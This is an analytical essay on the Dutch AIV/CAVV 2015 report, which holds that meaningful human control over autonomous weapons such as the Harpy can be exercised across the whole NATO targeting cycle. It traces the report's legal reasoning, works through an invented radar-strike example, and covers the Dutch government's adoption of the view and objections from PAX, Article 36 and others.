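# The Dutch AIV/CAVV view that human control over autonomous weapons spans the whole targeting cycle

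## The 2015 report and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has launched it. Since 2013, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much control the people who use such a weapon must keep. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV (Advisory Council on International Affairs) and the CAVV (Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law), argued that control must be judged over the whole targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing the result of an attack. On this view, a commander who approves a class of targets, such as enemy radar installations, and limits where and when the weapon may search for them can have meaningful human control without approving any particular radar. Meaningful human control here means enough control for a lawful, informed and accountable use of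 force. The two bodies held that nobody should use the weapon where people no longer have that control.

### Why the ministers asked

The AIV advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign and defence policy, and the CAVV advises them on international law. On 7 April 2015, foreign minister Bert Koenders and defence minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert sent the two bodies five questions. The ministers asked what autonomous weapons could do in military operations, now and in the future. They asked whether these weapons would change accountability for the use of force, and whether "meaningful human control" or another concept could help. They also asked whether the CAVV stood by its 2013 advice on armed drones, that the same law applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. The last two questions were about the two bodies' views on a proposed moratorium and how the Netherlands could best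 contribute to the international debate.

In the Dutch government's *Adviesaanvraag over autonome wapensystemen* (2015), the ministers wrote *betekenisvolle menselijke interventie*, literally "meaningful human intervention", where the English version has "control". The choice of word matters because the AIV and the CAVV went on to define an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can interrupt.

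The idea of a moratorium came from Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (April 2013), he urged states to halt national work on "lethal autonomous robotics" while they discussed what to do about it. Heyns doubted that machines could make the judgements of context and value that the law of war requires. He also asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if the machine complied with the law and saved lives overall. Two weeks later, in London, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has pressed for a pre-emptive ban.

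States discussed the subject at expert meetings in Geneva in May 2014 and April 2015 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), through which they negotiate limits on particular weapons. The ministers thought a consensus was emerging at the 2014 meeting on meaningful human control as a test, but opinions on its content differed widely. They wrote to the AIV and the CAVV for advice on this six days before the 2015 meeting opened. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2015), counted 18 of the 32 states in the opening debate as expressing interest in the concept, while France called it "too vague".

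A joint AIV/CAVV committee of eight, led by the retired lieutenant general Marcel Urlings, drafted the report. The other AIV members were Isabelle Duyvesteyn, Bibi van Ginkel and Mirjam van Reisen, and the CAVV members were Terry Gill, Larissa van den Herik, Hans Lammers and Wouter Werner. Cees Homan, a retired major general, was corresponding adviser. The committee also heard outside experts, including the Delft ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven and a programme director from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that had co-founded the campaign. The AIV and the CAVV both adopted the report in October 2015. It deals mainly with the ten years that followed, which have now passed.

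### In, on and out of the loop

The AIV and the CAVV start from a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and engaging (attacking) a target. So a drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it can refuel itself in mid-air. The two bodies then borrow a common scheme that sorts weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop".

With a human *in the loop*, a person selects the target and the weapon then carries out the attack. Guided munitions such as the Tomahawk cruise missile have worked this way for decades, and operators can redirect the latest Tomahawk in flight. The AIV and CAVV class such weapons as semi-autonomous.

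With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks individual targets while a person supervises and can step in. The report's examples are the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that protects frigates against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence missile. The AIV and the CAVV concede that, because engagements are so short, the controller may only manage to shut the system down after a mistake. Heyns had gone further, concluding that a supervisor who cannot keep up with the machine is in practice out of the loop.

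When a human is *out of the loop*, nobody can halt the attack after activation. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks radar installations that match its programmed criteria. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the period, but not which radar it will hit. The AIV and the CAVV found only a few weapons of this kind in service in 2015. However, the British Brimstone anti-armour missile shared most of their features, as did sensor-fused munitions, which scan the ground for vehicles.

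The AIV and the CAVV do not think the Harpy is outside human control, although this scheme makes it appear so. They explain why in two comments.

The word "loop" can refer to the *narrow loop*, in which the weapon selects and engages a specific target, or the *wider loop*, which is the entire targeting process. In the wider loop, people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, consider the consequences for civilians and decide whether to deploy at all. NATO has a fixed six-phase procedure for this. The many people involved in using the Harpy take part only in the wider loop.

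Heyns had already used the term "wider loop" in 2013, writing that humans would remain in it because they would program a robot's goals, activate it and, if necessary, deactivate it. The AIV and CAVV broadened the term to cover the full planning procedure and did not make deactivation a condition.

The AIV and the CAVV also argue that, strictly speaking, an autonomous weapon decides nothing when it selects a target. People restrict the weapon to a type of target, such as tanks or incoming missiles, and limit where and how long it operates. Within those limits, the software compares sensor signals with rules that humans wrote. A rifleman decides to use force just before firing, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon decides when deploying and activating it, and the two bodies trace accountability to that earlier decision.

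This seems right but incomplete. Choosing a class of targets determines what the weapon will attack only if the programmed description fits that class and nothing else nearby. The AIV and the CAVV themselves note that a weapon recognising vehicles by heat and shape might attack a school bus in a populated area.

### Autonomous and fully autonomous

In their report, the two bodies define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets "matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention. The definition also requires that a human decided to deploy the weapon knowing that the attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention".

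That last clause excludes the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, as well as any weapon that finds its own targets but that an operator can still call back. The AIV and the CAVV wrote that their definition reflected those in use elsewhere, including Heyns's. However, Heyns's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a human could still stop it. The Dutch category is therefore smaller, and it contains the hardest cases for anyone who wants to show that people remain in control.

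The report separately defines a *fully autonomous weapon* as one that would run the whole targeting process, from formulating the military objective to determining the time and place of its own deployment, and would act on rules it had learned or made for itself. Humans would then be "beyond the wider loop". The AIV and the CAVV thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a weapon within the next few decades, or that a state would want one. But they took seriously the possibility that growing complexity might erode human control without anybody intending it.

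Hardly anyone else in the wider debate used the term "fully autonomous weapon" as narrowly as the report does. The ministers themselves had described fully autonomous weapons as systems with artificial intelligence that could select targets and apply lethal force without human intervention, and had added that none existed yet. Apart from the artificial intelligence, that description is close to what the report calls simply an autonomous weapon, such as the Harpy, which already exists. Because definitions differ, two parties can both reject "fully autonomous weapons" and still disagree about the Harpy.

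### The rules that people must apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules recur throughout the report. *Distinction* requires attackers to attack only military targets, never civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires those who plan and carry out an attack to verify the target, to choose weapons, timing and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, and to suspend or cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

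Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before the weapon reaches the battlefield, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In the Netherlands, a committee of military personnel and defence officials advises the minister on these reviews.

The AIV and the CAVV found no reason to regard autonomous weapons as unlawful in themselves. They did not expect the weapons to apply the three rules independently within ten years, since proportionality in particular depends on context and partly on subjective judgement. People would have to apply the rules, and with a weapon that nobody can recall, they would have to do so before launch. The duty to cancel an attack would then have little practical effect. The two bodies therefore held that a commander may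 use such a weapon only when it is almost certain that the attack will not violate IHL.

### The rival standard: control over individual attacks

The British NGO Article 36 takes its name from the same treaty provision. It says in a background paper (Article 36, 2016) that it coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It had put the idea to delegates in November 2013, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), as a question about what such control consists of. By the first expert meeting, Article 36 (2014) wanted states to make such control an explicit legal requirement.

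The NGO argues that IHL places its obligations on people, who must judge each attack in the circumstances of the moment. A commander therefore needs enough information and control to predict what the weapon will do in that attack. Having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person might just press a button whenever a light comes on. The AIV and the CAVV accept this last point and use nearly the same example.

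Article 36's standard lets a human approve an attack without approving every target in it. In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), its statements to the April meeting, the NGO accepted that one attack can include several applications of force, provided the attack is limited in time and space. Its 2016 paper, published six months after the Dutch report, allows for one attack on several target objects. However, a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a fresh human legal judgement. The NGO worried that autonomy would tempt armed forces to stretch the idea of "an attack" until a single approval covered a large operation, with unlawful strikes hidden inside a plan that looked acceptable overall.

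The AIV and the CAVV asked whether humans should have to authorise each individual attack, cited the NGO's position, and rejected that standard. They said any evaluation of meaningful human control should focus on the entire targeting process. Their reason, given in half a sentence, was that the "human intent to use lethal force" plays a vital role in that process. Presumably they meant that people form this intent when they set the objective, choose the type of target and decide to deploy the weapon, and that a sensor finding a match adds nothing to it.

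The AIV and the CAVV also responded to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting an attack. They answered that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the catapult, and that only modern weapons can be redirected or called off at all. This is a good reply to a demand for continuous oversight, but a weaker one to the NGO Article 36, because a catapult shot is a single attack that ends moments after the crew has aimed it, while a weapon that searches an area may meet circumstances that nobody foresaw at launch.

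The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. The Dutch bodies cite the NGO's list of what weakens control: longer operation, a wider area, broader target criteria and more people or objects that might fit them. They also note that the law treats a series of directly related attacks as one attack when assessing proportionality. The two sides disagree about how much a single human decision may cover. The NGO insists that there is a limit beyond which somebody must judge again, though it gives no figure in hours or square kilometres. The AIV and the CAVV treat control as stronger or weaker depending on the conditions of deployment, and they do not say at what point one decision to launch covers too much.

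## How humans exercise control across the six phases of targeting

If people control an autonomous weapon by what they decide before launch, those decisions have to settle what a soldier would otherwise judge on the spot. The AIV and the CAVV rely on NATO's targeting procedure for this. A table annexed to their report lists the IHL rules that apply in each of the procedure's six phases. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) describes the same phases in more detail, and the Dutch report cites an earlier version of it.

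Roorda starts from the point that IHL requires the effects of an attack to be lawful, but no rule requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh proportionality. People can therefore lawfully use a weapon that can do neither, provided they use it only where that inability does no harm.

Suppose a NATO force wants to use a munition like the Harpy against an enemy's mobile air-defence radars. The mission and its figures are invented.

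### From objectives to assessment

**Phase 1, objectives.** NATO's governing body, the North Atlantic Council, gives the force commander strategic goals and approves broad types of target. The commander turns the goals into operational ones. IHL serves mainly as a guideline at this stage, but the objectives must already comply with it, the operation's mandate and the law on when states may use force. In the example, the objective is to let friendly aircraft fly safely over a stretch of coast, and the Council has approved air-defence radars as a type of target. Staff pass on the objective and the effect they want, putting the radars out of action.

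In **phase 2, target development**, the main rule is distinction. Staff may select an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. They also list what nobody may attack, such as hospitals and embassies. In the example, intelligence officers describe the signal of the enemy's radars and map the civilian transmitters that resemble them, such as weather radars. The description and the map go to the next phase.

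Harpy-type munitions fit NATO's procedure badly. Roorda distinguishes a particular enemy vehicle at a known location from enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a force comes across a vehicle of that type, staff normally gather more information about it and seek approval before attacking, which NATO calls dynamic targeting. A Harpy-type munition finds a target radar after launch and strikes it without those steps, so people have to approve the whole type of target beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the Dutch approach largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting.

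**Phase 3, capabilities analysis.** Staff compare the available weapons with the target and discard any that would not work or could not be used lawfully. Distinction and precaution are the main rules. In the example, staff consider jamming the radars and sending a crewed aircraft, but the radars move often and transmit only briefly, so a munition that can wait overhead has the best chance. They then give the commander the options and their risks.

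**Phase 4, the commander's decision and force assignment.** The commander chooses a weapon and a unit, using detailed estimates of civilian harm. Proportionality and precaution are the main rules. In the example, staff first propose a search area of 400 square kilometres. Civilian transmitters that resemble the target occur in the region at a density of 0.005 per square kilometre, so this area would hold two on average. The commander cuts the search area to 100 square kilometres, which lowers the average to 0.5, and requires a signal filter that rejects 90% of such transmitters, so an average of 0.05 would pass the filter. The unit receives the munition along with these limits. According to Roorda, a commander may set stricter or looser limits depending on how far the unit can be trusted to comply with the law during the mission.

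**Phase 5, mission planning and execution.** The unit repeats much of this work in finer detail, looking at the time of attack, civilian movements and what might go wrong. Proportionality and precaution apply again. In the example, the unit checks the map against fresh intelligence, limits the search to 30 minutes and launches the munition. Twenty minutes later a radar starts transmitting and the munition dives on it. The last person to make a legal judgement did so before launch, without knowing which radar the munition would hit.

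Roorda calls this moment the point of "no return". A sniper reaches it on pulling the trigger, while operators who can redirect a cruise missile in flight reach it when redirecting is no longer feasible. The person who lets the process pass this point must consider both the situation at launch and how it might change before the weapon takes effect. Critics of the Dutch view have focused on those later changes.

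In phase 6, assessment, people establish what the attack achieved, whether it harmed civilians and whether everyone complied with IHL. Their findings go back into phase 1 and shape the next operation. If the munition in the example had hit a weather radar, investigators would want to know whether the map was out of date or the filter had failed. The AIV and the CAVV say this feedback strengthens control, though only over later launches. The feedback depends on evidence, and they cite Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor at the UN, who noted that existing unmanned weapons did not store the information investigators would need. The two bodies suggest fitting autonomous weapons with a recorder that sends data to a database.

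According to a note under the table, the real process is iterative and often does not follow clearly defined steps. Several IHL rules also matter in more than one phase. Roorda adds that staff carry out some phases at the same time and, because weapons are scarce, often choose targets to suit the weapons they have. These points do little to weaken the Dutch argument, which requires people to make the legal judgements before launch, but not in a fixed order.

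### What strengthens or weakens control

The commander in the example reduced the risk by changing the search area and the target criteria. The NGO Article 36 includes both in its list, along with the duration of the attack and the number of similar objects nearby. Drawing on a talk by Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the AIV and the CAVV add that control is also stronger when the weapon has a narrow task, cannot move far and operates in surroundings that change little. By these measures, control is much stronger over a ship-mounted gun that fires only at incoming missiles than over a weapon that travels through a city for hours looking for vehicles.

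In the invented example, if civilian transmitters are scattered at random, the search area in the original plan has about an 86% chance of containing at least one that the munition could mistake for a target. The smaller area reduces this chance to 39%, and adding the filter reduces it to 5%. Near a port with ten times as many similar transmitters, even the smaller area and the filter together would again leave an average of 0.5 transmitters that the munition could mistake for a target. A longer search would also raise the risk, because more civilian transmitters might switch on or move into the area.

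Target criteria matter because a weapon responds to signs of a target, which other things may share. The school bus in the Dutch report is at risk for this reason, and Article 36 (2013) warned that a tractor or a lorry could match the heat signature that a sensor-fused munition is set to detect. Such criteria might be good enough on an empty plain but would not be on a school route, even with the same weapon and software.

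Such estimates depend on accurate information. If the filter rejected 50% of the civilian transmitters on this coast instead of the 90% the commander had assumed, the remaining average would be 0.25, five times the estimate. The average alone also cannot show whether the attack is proportionate, since that also depends on how many people are near each transmitter and how much the enemy radar matters. The AIV and the CAVV hold that nobody can justify deploying an autonomous weapon if its impact on civilians cannot be quantified in advance. They do not say whether a 5% chance of a mistaken target would be compatible with the near certainty of lawfulness they require.

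Roorda points out that, paradoxically, the more sophisticated a weapon is, the harder it may be to foresee how it will respond, and the more a commander may want to restrict it.

### What the people in the process must know

Taking part in the six phases is not enough if those involved do not understand what they are approving. The AIV and the CAVV therefore adopt three components of meaningful human control:

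- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force complies with international law.
- Developers design the weapon and test it in a realistic environment, and armed forces train people properly, so that they deploy it judiciously.

The components come from *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their third component ended with "effective control over the use of the weapon", which the Dutch version replaces with judicious deployment. The change puts more weight on the decision to launch. It may not matter much, because Horowitz and Scharre thought trained people could have effective control even over a weapon they cannot recall, as long as they understand how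 it will work and where it will not.

An operator who merely presses a button when it lights up lacks the information that the second component requires. A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies on instruments, but gets enough information from them to make a lawful decision. The operator is closer to the moment of attack than a commander who launches a Harpy, but has less control if the commander knows the target type, the area and the weapon's limits. This comparison is probably the best argument for looking at the whole targeting process, since it shows that human approval just before each strike may be worth very little.

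The components are less useful for deciding whether existing practice is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre derived them from statements by advocates of meaningful human control and from how armed forces already use weapons. They also considered it impractical to adopt any definition that would rule out weapons whose use is now uncontroversial. Most of those weapons will therefore meet the resulting standard. The components also don't specify how much information is "sufficient" when a weapon searches a large area for a long time.

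### Who is responsible for an unlawful attack

The AIV and the CAVV argue that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's attack moves to the commander who decides to deploy it and potentially to the person who activates it. When a soldier shoots a civilian, by contrast, investigators can begin with the person who fired. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon without sufficient certainty that the attack will comply with IHL is already acting unlawfully. The weapon's complexity and the time between activation and attack do not excuse the commander, because both are reasons for more restraint.

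The AIV and CAVV were answering a claim that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic and published six months before the Dutch report, argues that a machine cannot commit a crime because it cannot have criminal intent. A court could convict the commander directly only if he or she had deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this doctrine would not cover the acts of a machine, since they are not crimes. Even if courts set that problem aside, a commander may not have known what the weapon would do or been able to stop it.

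Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* is about weapons without meaningful human control, and it said such weapons did not yet exist. The AIV and the CAVV defend weapons that remain under such control, so the two reports contradict each other less directly than they first seem to. The Dutch bodies also agree with Human Rights Watch that a weapon cannot be a subordinate. However, much of the reasoning in *Mind the Gap* applies to any weapon whose commander does not know which target it will attack.

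Under Dutch criminal law, a commander can be liable for a war crime through recklessness, which means knowingly accepting a substantial risk that deploying the weapon would lead to the crime. The AIV and the CAVV give the examples of using a weapon in a type of situation it was not designed for, or leaving it to poorly trained operators.

Recklessness may not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, because Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires intent and knowledge. For the consequences of an act, this means that the accused either meant to cause them or was aware that they would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The AIV and the CAVV admit that most scholars think this excludes recklessness, and that the court's case law generally supports that reading. If so, they write, "there would be an accountability gap". But they add that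 judges could still read the article differently and that every national legal system has some form of liability for recklessness.

Suppose the munition in the invented mission destroys a civilian radar and kills its technicians. If the commander had approved the original plan, knowing that the area probably held two similar transmitters, a Dutch court might well find the commander reckless. Under the stricter reading of Article 30, prosecutors would have to show that the commander knew such a strike would happen in the ordinary course of events. That would be much harder, since the munition could just as easily have hit an enemy radar. If the commander had used the smaller area and a well-tested filter, the commander might not be criminally liable under either standard.

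The AIV and the CAVV regard an unforeseeable failure of an autonomous weapon as not fundamentally different from the failure of any other weapon, although they accept that failures become more likely as weapons grow more complex. Human Rights Watch objects that if nobody can be punished, the law neither deters future unlawful attacks nor gives victims justice, and that compensation alone is no substitute. They disagree partly about how many deaths in war the law should treat as accidents.

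Both reports say that a state can be responsible for what its weapons do, but that individual victims would probably not find it easy to sue. The Dutch report's summary states without qualification that there is no accountability gap as long as humans decide on deployment. But its accountability chapter supports only the narrower claim that national courts can punish a reckless commander if they are willing to prosecute and can prove what the commander knew. If they do not prosecute, the International Criminal Court may be unable to do so in their place.

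### When control fails

To control a weapon, people must be able to predict how it will behave in a given situation and explain its behaviour afterwards. The AIV and the CAVV wrote that meaningful human control will "cease to exist" once people can no longer predict what the weapon will do. They did not expect this within ten years but did not rule it out in the longer term.

Humans could lose control if weapons learned from experience and changed their own rules. After launch, a weapon might then apply a different target description from the one staff approved in phase 2, and earlier tests would have covered a version that no longer existed. Armed forces might also hand some or all command to computers, which could activate weapons by accident. Phases 4 and 5 might then include no human decision to which anyone could trace responsibility.

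Gradual loss of control through growing complexity is harder to guard against, because all six phases could continue as before while the people in them understood less and less of what they approved. If a radar-seeking munition adjusted its own filter between missions, a commander could still approve every launch without a sound basis for the figure of 0.05.

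## The government's adoption of the view in 2016 and the objections to it

The Dutch cabinet made the report's view government policy on 4 March 2016, just over four months after the report came out. In *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) told parliament that the cabinet shared the report's main conclusion and saw its recommendations as supporting and supplementing existing policy. The ministers adopted the report's definition of an autonomous weapon, including the clause that nobody can stop the attack. They also adopted its account of human control in the "wider loop" of the whole targeting cycle, and agreed that such control is meaningful and requires no new law.

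The ministers accepted that autonomous weapons would have a role in the Dutch armed forces. They promised that whenever they bought weapons with autonomous functions, they would tell parliament that the defence ministry's legal committee had reviewed them. They rejected fully autonomous weapons because, they argued, a state could not comply with international law when using them. This rejection did little to limit the government's choice of weapons, because nobody had built a weapon that was fully autonomous in the report's narrow sense, and the AIV and the CAVV expected none for decades.

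The *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, contains questions about the letter from members of five parties and the ministers' replies of 30 May. The Socialist Party (SP) asked whether human control could really be limited to programming the weapon, choosing the type of target and deciding when to activate it. The ministers answered that target selection and attack may in principle be autonomous if there is sufficient human control before and after the critical phase and the use of the weapon is lawful. They added that, with the technology of the time, this would be possible in very few scenarios. The Netherlands had no such weapons and did not plan to acquire any.

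The ministers also told the SP that no weapon has meaningful human control built into it. Control depends on how people use the weapon and in what context, so they might have control when they use a munition over open sea but not when they use the same munition over a city. An assessment after an attack can only improve later attacks, so control over any one attack depends entirely on what people do before launch.

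### When circumstances change after launch

PAX, whose programme director had advised the AIV/CAVV committee, objected that a lawful attack can become unlawful while the weapon is searching. *Killer robots*, a PAX policy brief of April 2016, gave three examples: an enemy tank drives into a populated area, fleeing civilians arrive near the target, or enemy troops surrender. The SP asked whether meaningful human control is missing if a weapon stays in the air for a long time and people then find a reason to abort. The social-liberal party D66 pointed out that commanders may plan with incomplete or wrong intelligence, and asked whether people should always be able to intervene.

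This objection rests on the legal duty to suspend or cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which the AIV and the CAVV themselves include under precaution. But their definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once launched, so a commander who launches one cannot carry out that duty while it searches for a target.

This does not make every such weapon unlawful. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, and few people would say that firing one always violates the duty to cancel an attack. The duty presumably applies to people who learn of the change and can still act on it. But a munition that searches for hours leaves far more time for such news to arrive than a shell does. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report by Amoroso and Tamburrini for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that the Dutch approach separates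 a state's duty of care towards civilians from its ability to fulfil that duty through its agents. The duty to take precautions also applies to the choice of weapon, so a commander who has a recallable munition that would work just as well may be obliged to use it.

The ministers replied that the commander must deal with possible changes before launch. Commanders do not use the weapon if they judge it unsuitable, for instance because circumstances may change in ways that affect the result. The ministers told D66 that commanders also consider whether there are enough safeguards to minimise the risk to civilians when a situation changes quickly. When D66 asked whether people must always be able to intervene, the ministers said no, because their definition assumes that nobody can. This answer only repeats the definition, but D66 wanted to know whether weapons that fit it are acceptable.

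A commander can follow the ministers' rule if he or she knows what changes are likely and the search is short. Suppose civilians come near an enemy radar at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that some will arrive is about 5% during a 30-minute search and about 45% during a six-hour search. A commander who knows this can refuse the longer search. A commander with outdated intelligence may think that nobody goes there and launch in good faith. Bad intelligence also misleads people who choose each target themselves, but they can call off a recallable weapon if better information arrives in time.

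The AIV and the CAVV mention that engineers could fit a fail-safe mechanism that switches off a malfunctioning weapon. This would not help in PAX's examples, where the weapon works as designed but the situation has changed.

Surrender is probably the hardest case for the Dutch view. The AIV and the CAVV expect that, for the foreseeable future, no weapon will be able to tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or has surrendered. They do describe a South Korean sentry robot, the Samsung SGR-A1, that recognises raised arms and then holds its fire. But it guards a buffer zone closed to civilians, where recognising one gesture may be enough. Foresight is a much better safeguard when a weapon attacks missiles or radars than when it attacks people. The two bodies seem to accept much of this. They think autonomous weapons will generally satisfy IHL at sea, under water, in the air and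 in sparsely populated areas, but that in many other cases commanders may lack the necessary certainty.

### Whether the concept is too broad

When the report came out, PAX (2015) called the wider loop a "loophole". It objected that the AIV and the CAVV placed human control so early in the process that people no longer controlled selection and attack. PAX also thought that the two bodies had defined the problem away by disapproving only of weapons that they themselves said hardly anyone would build. In its 2016 brief, PAX asked who would limit the parameters. It asked whether a weapon could search a street, a city or a whole country, whether it could search for an hour or a month, and whether it could target anyone in uniform or every man over 16.

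The Labour Party (PvdA), part of the governing coalition, had similar doubts. Its members asked whether the wider loop added a category to the usual three and made the definition too broad, and whether people needed more direct influence over the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini later called the Dutch approach "overly permissive", especially for weapons that loiter in areas where civilians live.

The ministers replied that they had deliberately chosen a definition that covers some existing weapons. They said states could learn what to require of future weapons by studying how people control these existing ones. They described the six phases again and said states should discuss the wider loop in Geneva. When the SP asked them to show, if necessary with an example, where meaningful human control ends, they said they could not give an exact boundary because every situation is different.

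Some planned attacks would fail the Dutch test, because the commander needs adequate information and must be almost certain that the attack will be lawful. A weapon that spent a day searching a busy city for vehicles to attack would fail, and so would one that attacked every man over 16, since neither age nor sex makes someone a lawful target. But IHL already forbids both attacks. The ministers required both sufficient human control and lawful use, and gave no example of a use that would be lawful but insufficiently controlled.

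The AIV and the CAVV might not see this as a defect. They regard meaningful human control as a standard that follows from existing law and practice, and they want lawyers and commanders to use it when applying that law. PAX wants a further limit that would apply even when existing law is followed.

The difference also appears in an exchange about landmines. The SP said states had banned mines partly because people lacked meaningful control over them. Soldiers decide where to lay a mine and what will set it off, but nobody decides whether to kill the person who steps on it. The ministers answered that states had banned anti-personnel mines because of their effects, such as unnecessary suffering and the failure to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They saw no separate objection based on control.

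GroenLinks, the green party, asked about weapons that attack several times, or even fight an entire war according to a plan made beforehand. The ministers could not imagine a weapon fighting an entire war this way. They said that several attacks by one weapon are essentially no different from several attacks by several weapons, and that there must be meaningful human control in every attack. This sounds close to the NGO Article 36's standard, which the AIV and the CAVV had rejected. However, Article 36 holds that one decision to launch cannot cover several attacks, and the ministers did not say whether they agreed.

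The ministers' use of terms made it harder to judge how broad the concept was. When the SP asked for examples of autonomous weapons under sufficient control, the ministers named the Patriot and the Goalkeeper. The adopted definition excludes both because operators supervise them. In one reply in the Tweede Kamer record, the ministers agreed that some existing weapons meet the definition, and in another they wrote that "lethal autonomous weapon systems" did not yet exist.

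### Control during the attack

GroenLinks favoured a ban on autonomous weapons and wanted the government to insist that people remain at least "on the loop", able to watch the weapon and step in. The SP asked whether the ministers agreed with NGOs and scientists that human control is crucial at the moment of selection and attack. The ministers disagreed. They said that weapons that select and attack targets themselves already exist, and that what matters is that people weigh the decision carefully beforehand and that the commander can account for it afterwards.

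The existence of such weapons shows that some states accept them, but not that people have enough control over them. A better argument against the GroenLinks position is that a supervisor may have only seconds to react, as with the Goalkeeper. Another is that supervision requires a communications link. The AIV and the CAVV count the ability to operate where communication is difficult or impossible as an advantage of autonomous weapons, and an armed force that had to keep a person on the loop would lose this advantage.

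But the argument about seconds does not apply to a munition that searches for a long time. In the invented mission against coastal radars, the munition flew for twenty minutes before it found a target. A supervisor with a working link could have called it off at any point before then, for example after a report that civilians had reached the area. Supervision would therefore be most useful for the weapons that the Dutch definition was written to cover.

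Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a graded rule instead of a single standard. By default, a person must choose the target, perhaps from options that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions:

- A program may select the target and a person must approve it, if people identified the target beforehand or have confirmed that there are no civilians in the area.
- A program may select and attack while a person holds a veto, if the weapon defends an inhabited site or vehicle, as Israel's Iron Dome does against rockets.

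One alternative to the Dutch approach would never allow a weapon to select and attack targets without human involvement after activation, because a person can check whether the people under attack have surrendered or are wounded. This would rule out the Harpy even in a desert or on the high seas, since someone would still have to approve each target. The proposal gives commanders clearer instructions than the Dutch approach, but it prohibits some uses that pose almost no risk to civilians.

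The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) moved closer to the critics' position. PAX claimed in 2016 that the ICRC already advised states to keep human control over the critical functions. The ministers disputed this, quoting the ICRC as saying that it "remains unclear" whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon operates. They said they understood this reservation and concluded that armed forces should avoid using such weapons in unpredictable or rapidly changing situations. By 2019 the ICRC was firmer, stating that "human control in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what international humanitarian law requires, in a passage quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini.

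### Ekelhof's bombing mission

The best evidence for the Dutch view comes from how armed forces already work. Merel Ekelhof presented this evidence in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives her own views, not the organisation's. She had attended the AIV/CAVV committee's meetings as a doctoral student and observer. The post was part of a research project for which she interviewed or spoke with more than 50 practitioners, took courses on targeting and observed military exercises.

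She describes a pilot who flies an F-16 to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already examined and approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, probably without seeing it. When the on-board computer indicates the best moment, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis.

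Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the pilot, because control is distributed over many people who make critical decisions at different stages, sometimes before anyone has chosen a weapon. Viewed alone, the pilot might seem to be just a person who presses a button when a light comes on, and both the AIV/CAVV and the NGO Article 36 think such a person has no real control. Ekelhof would ask whether the military organisation as a whole ensures control over critical targeting decisions. She also warns that states could weaken existing law if they adopted new rules based on a misunderstanding of how targeting works.

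This supports the Dutch claim that the last person to act need not make the legal judgement. It also counts against any rule that only requires a human to press the final button, because the pilot in her example satisfies that rule while contributing little to choosing the target.

However, the people in Ekelhof's example knew exactly what they were attacking. They had chosen one compound that could not move, checked it and entered its coordinates, so the bombs did not select a target. People who launch a Harpy approve a description of a target, and the munition later finds something that fits it. Ekelhof shows that many people can share a judgement about a known target, but not that they can judge equally well a target that nobody has identified yet, as the Dutch view requires. A study of an actual mission with a loitering munition would be a better test.

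Her account is also mainly a description of practice. Armed forces may spread control over many people for good reasons and still have too little of it at the time of the attack. Even in her example, the pilot could hold the bombs if an order to abort arrived before release.

### Human dignity

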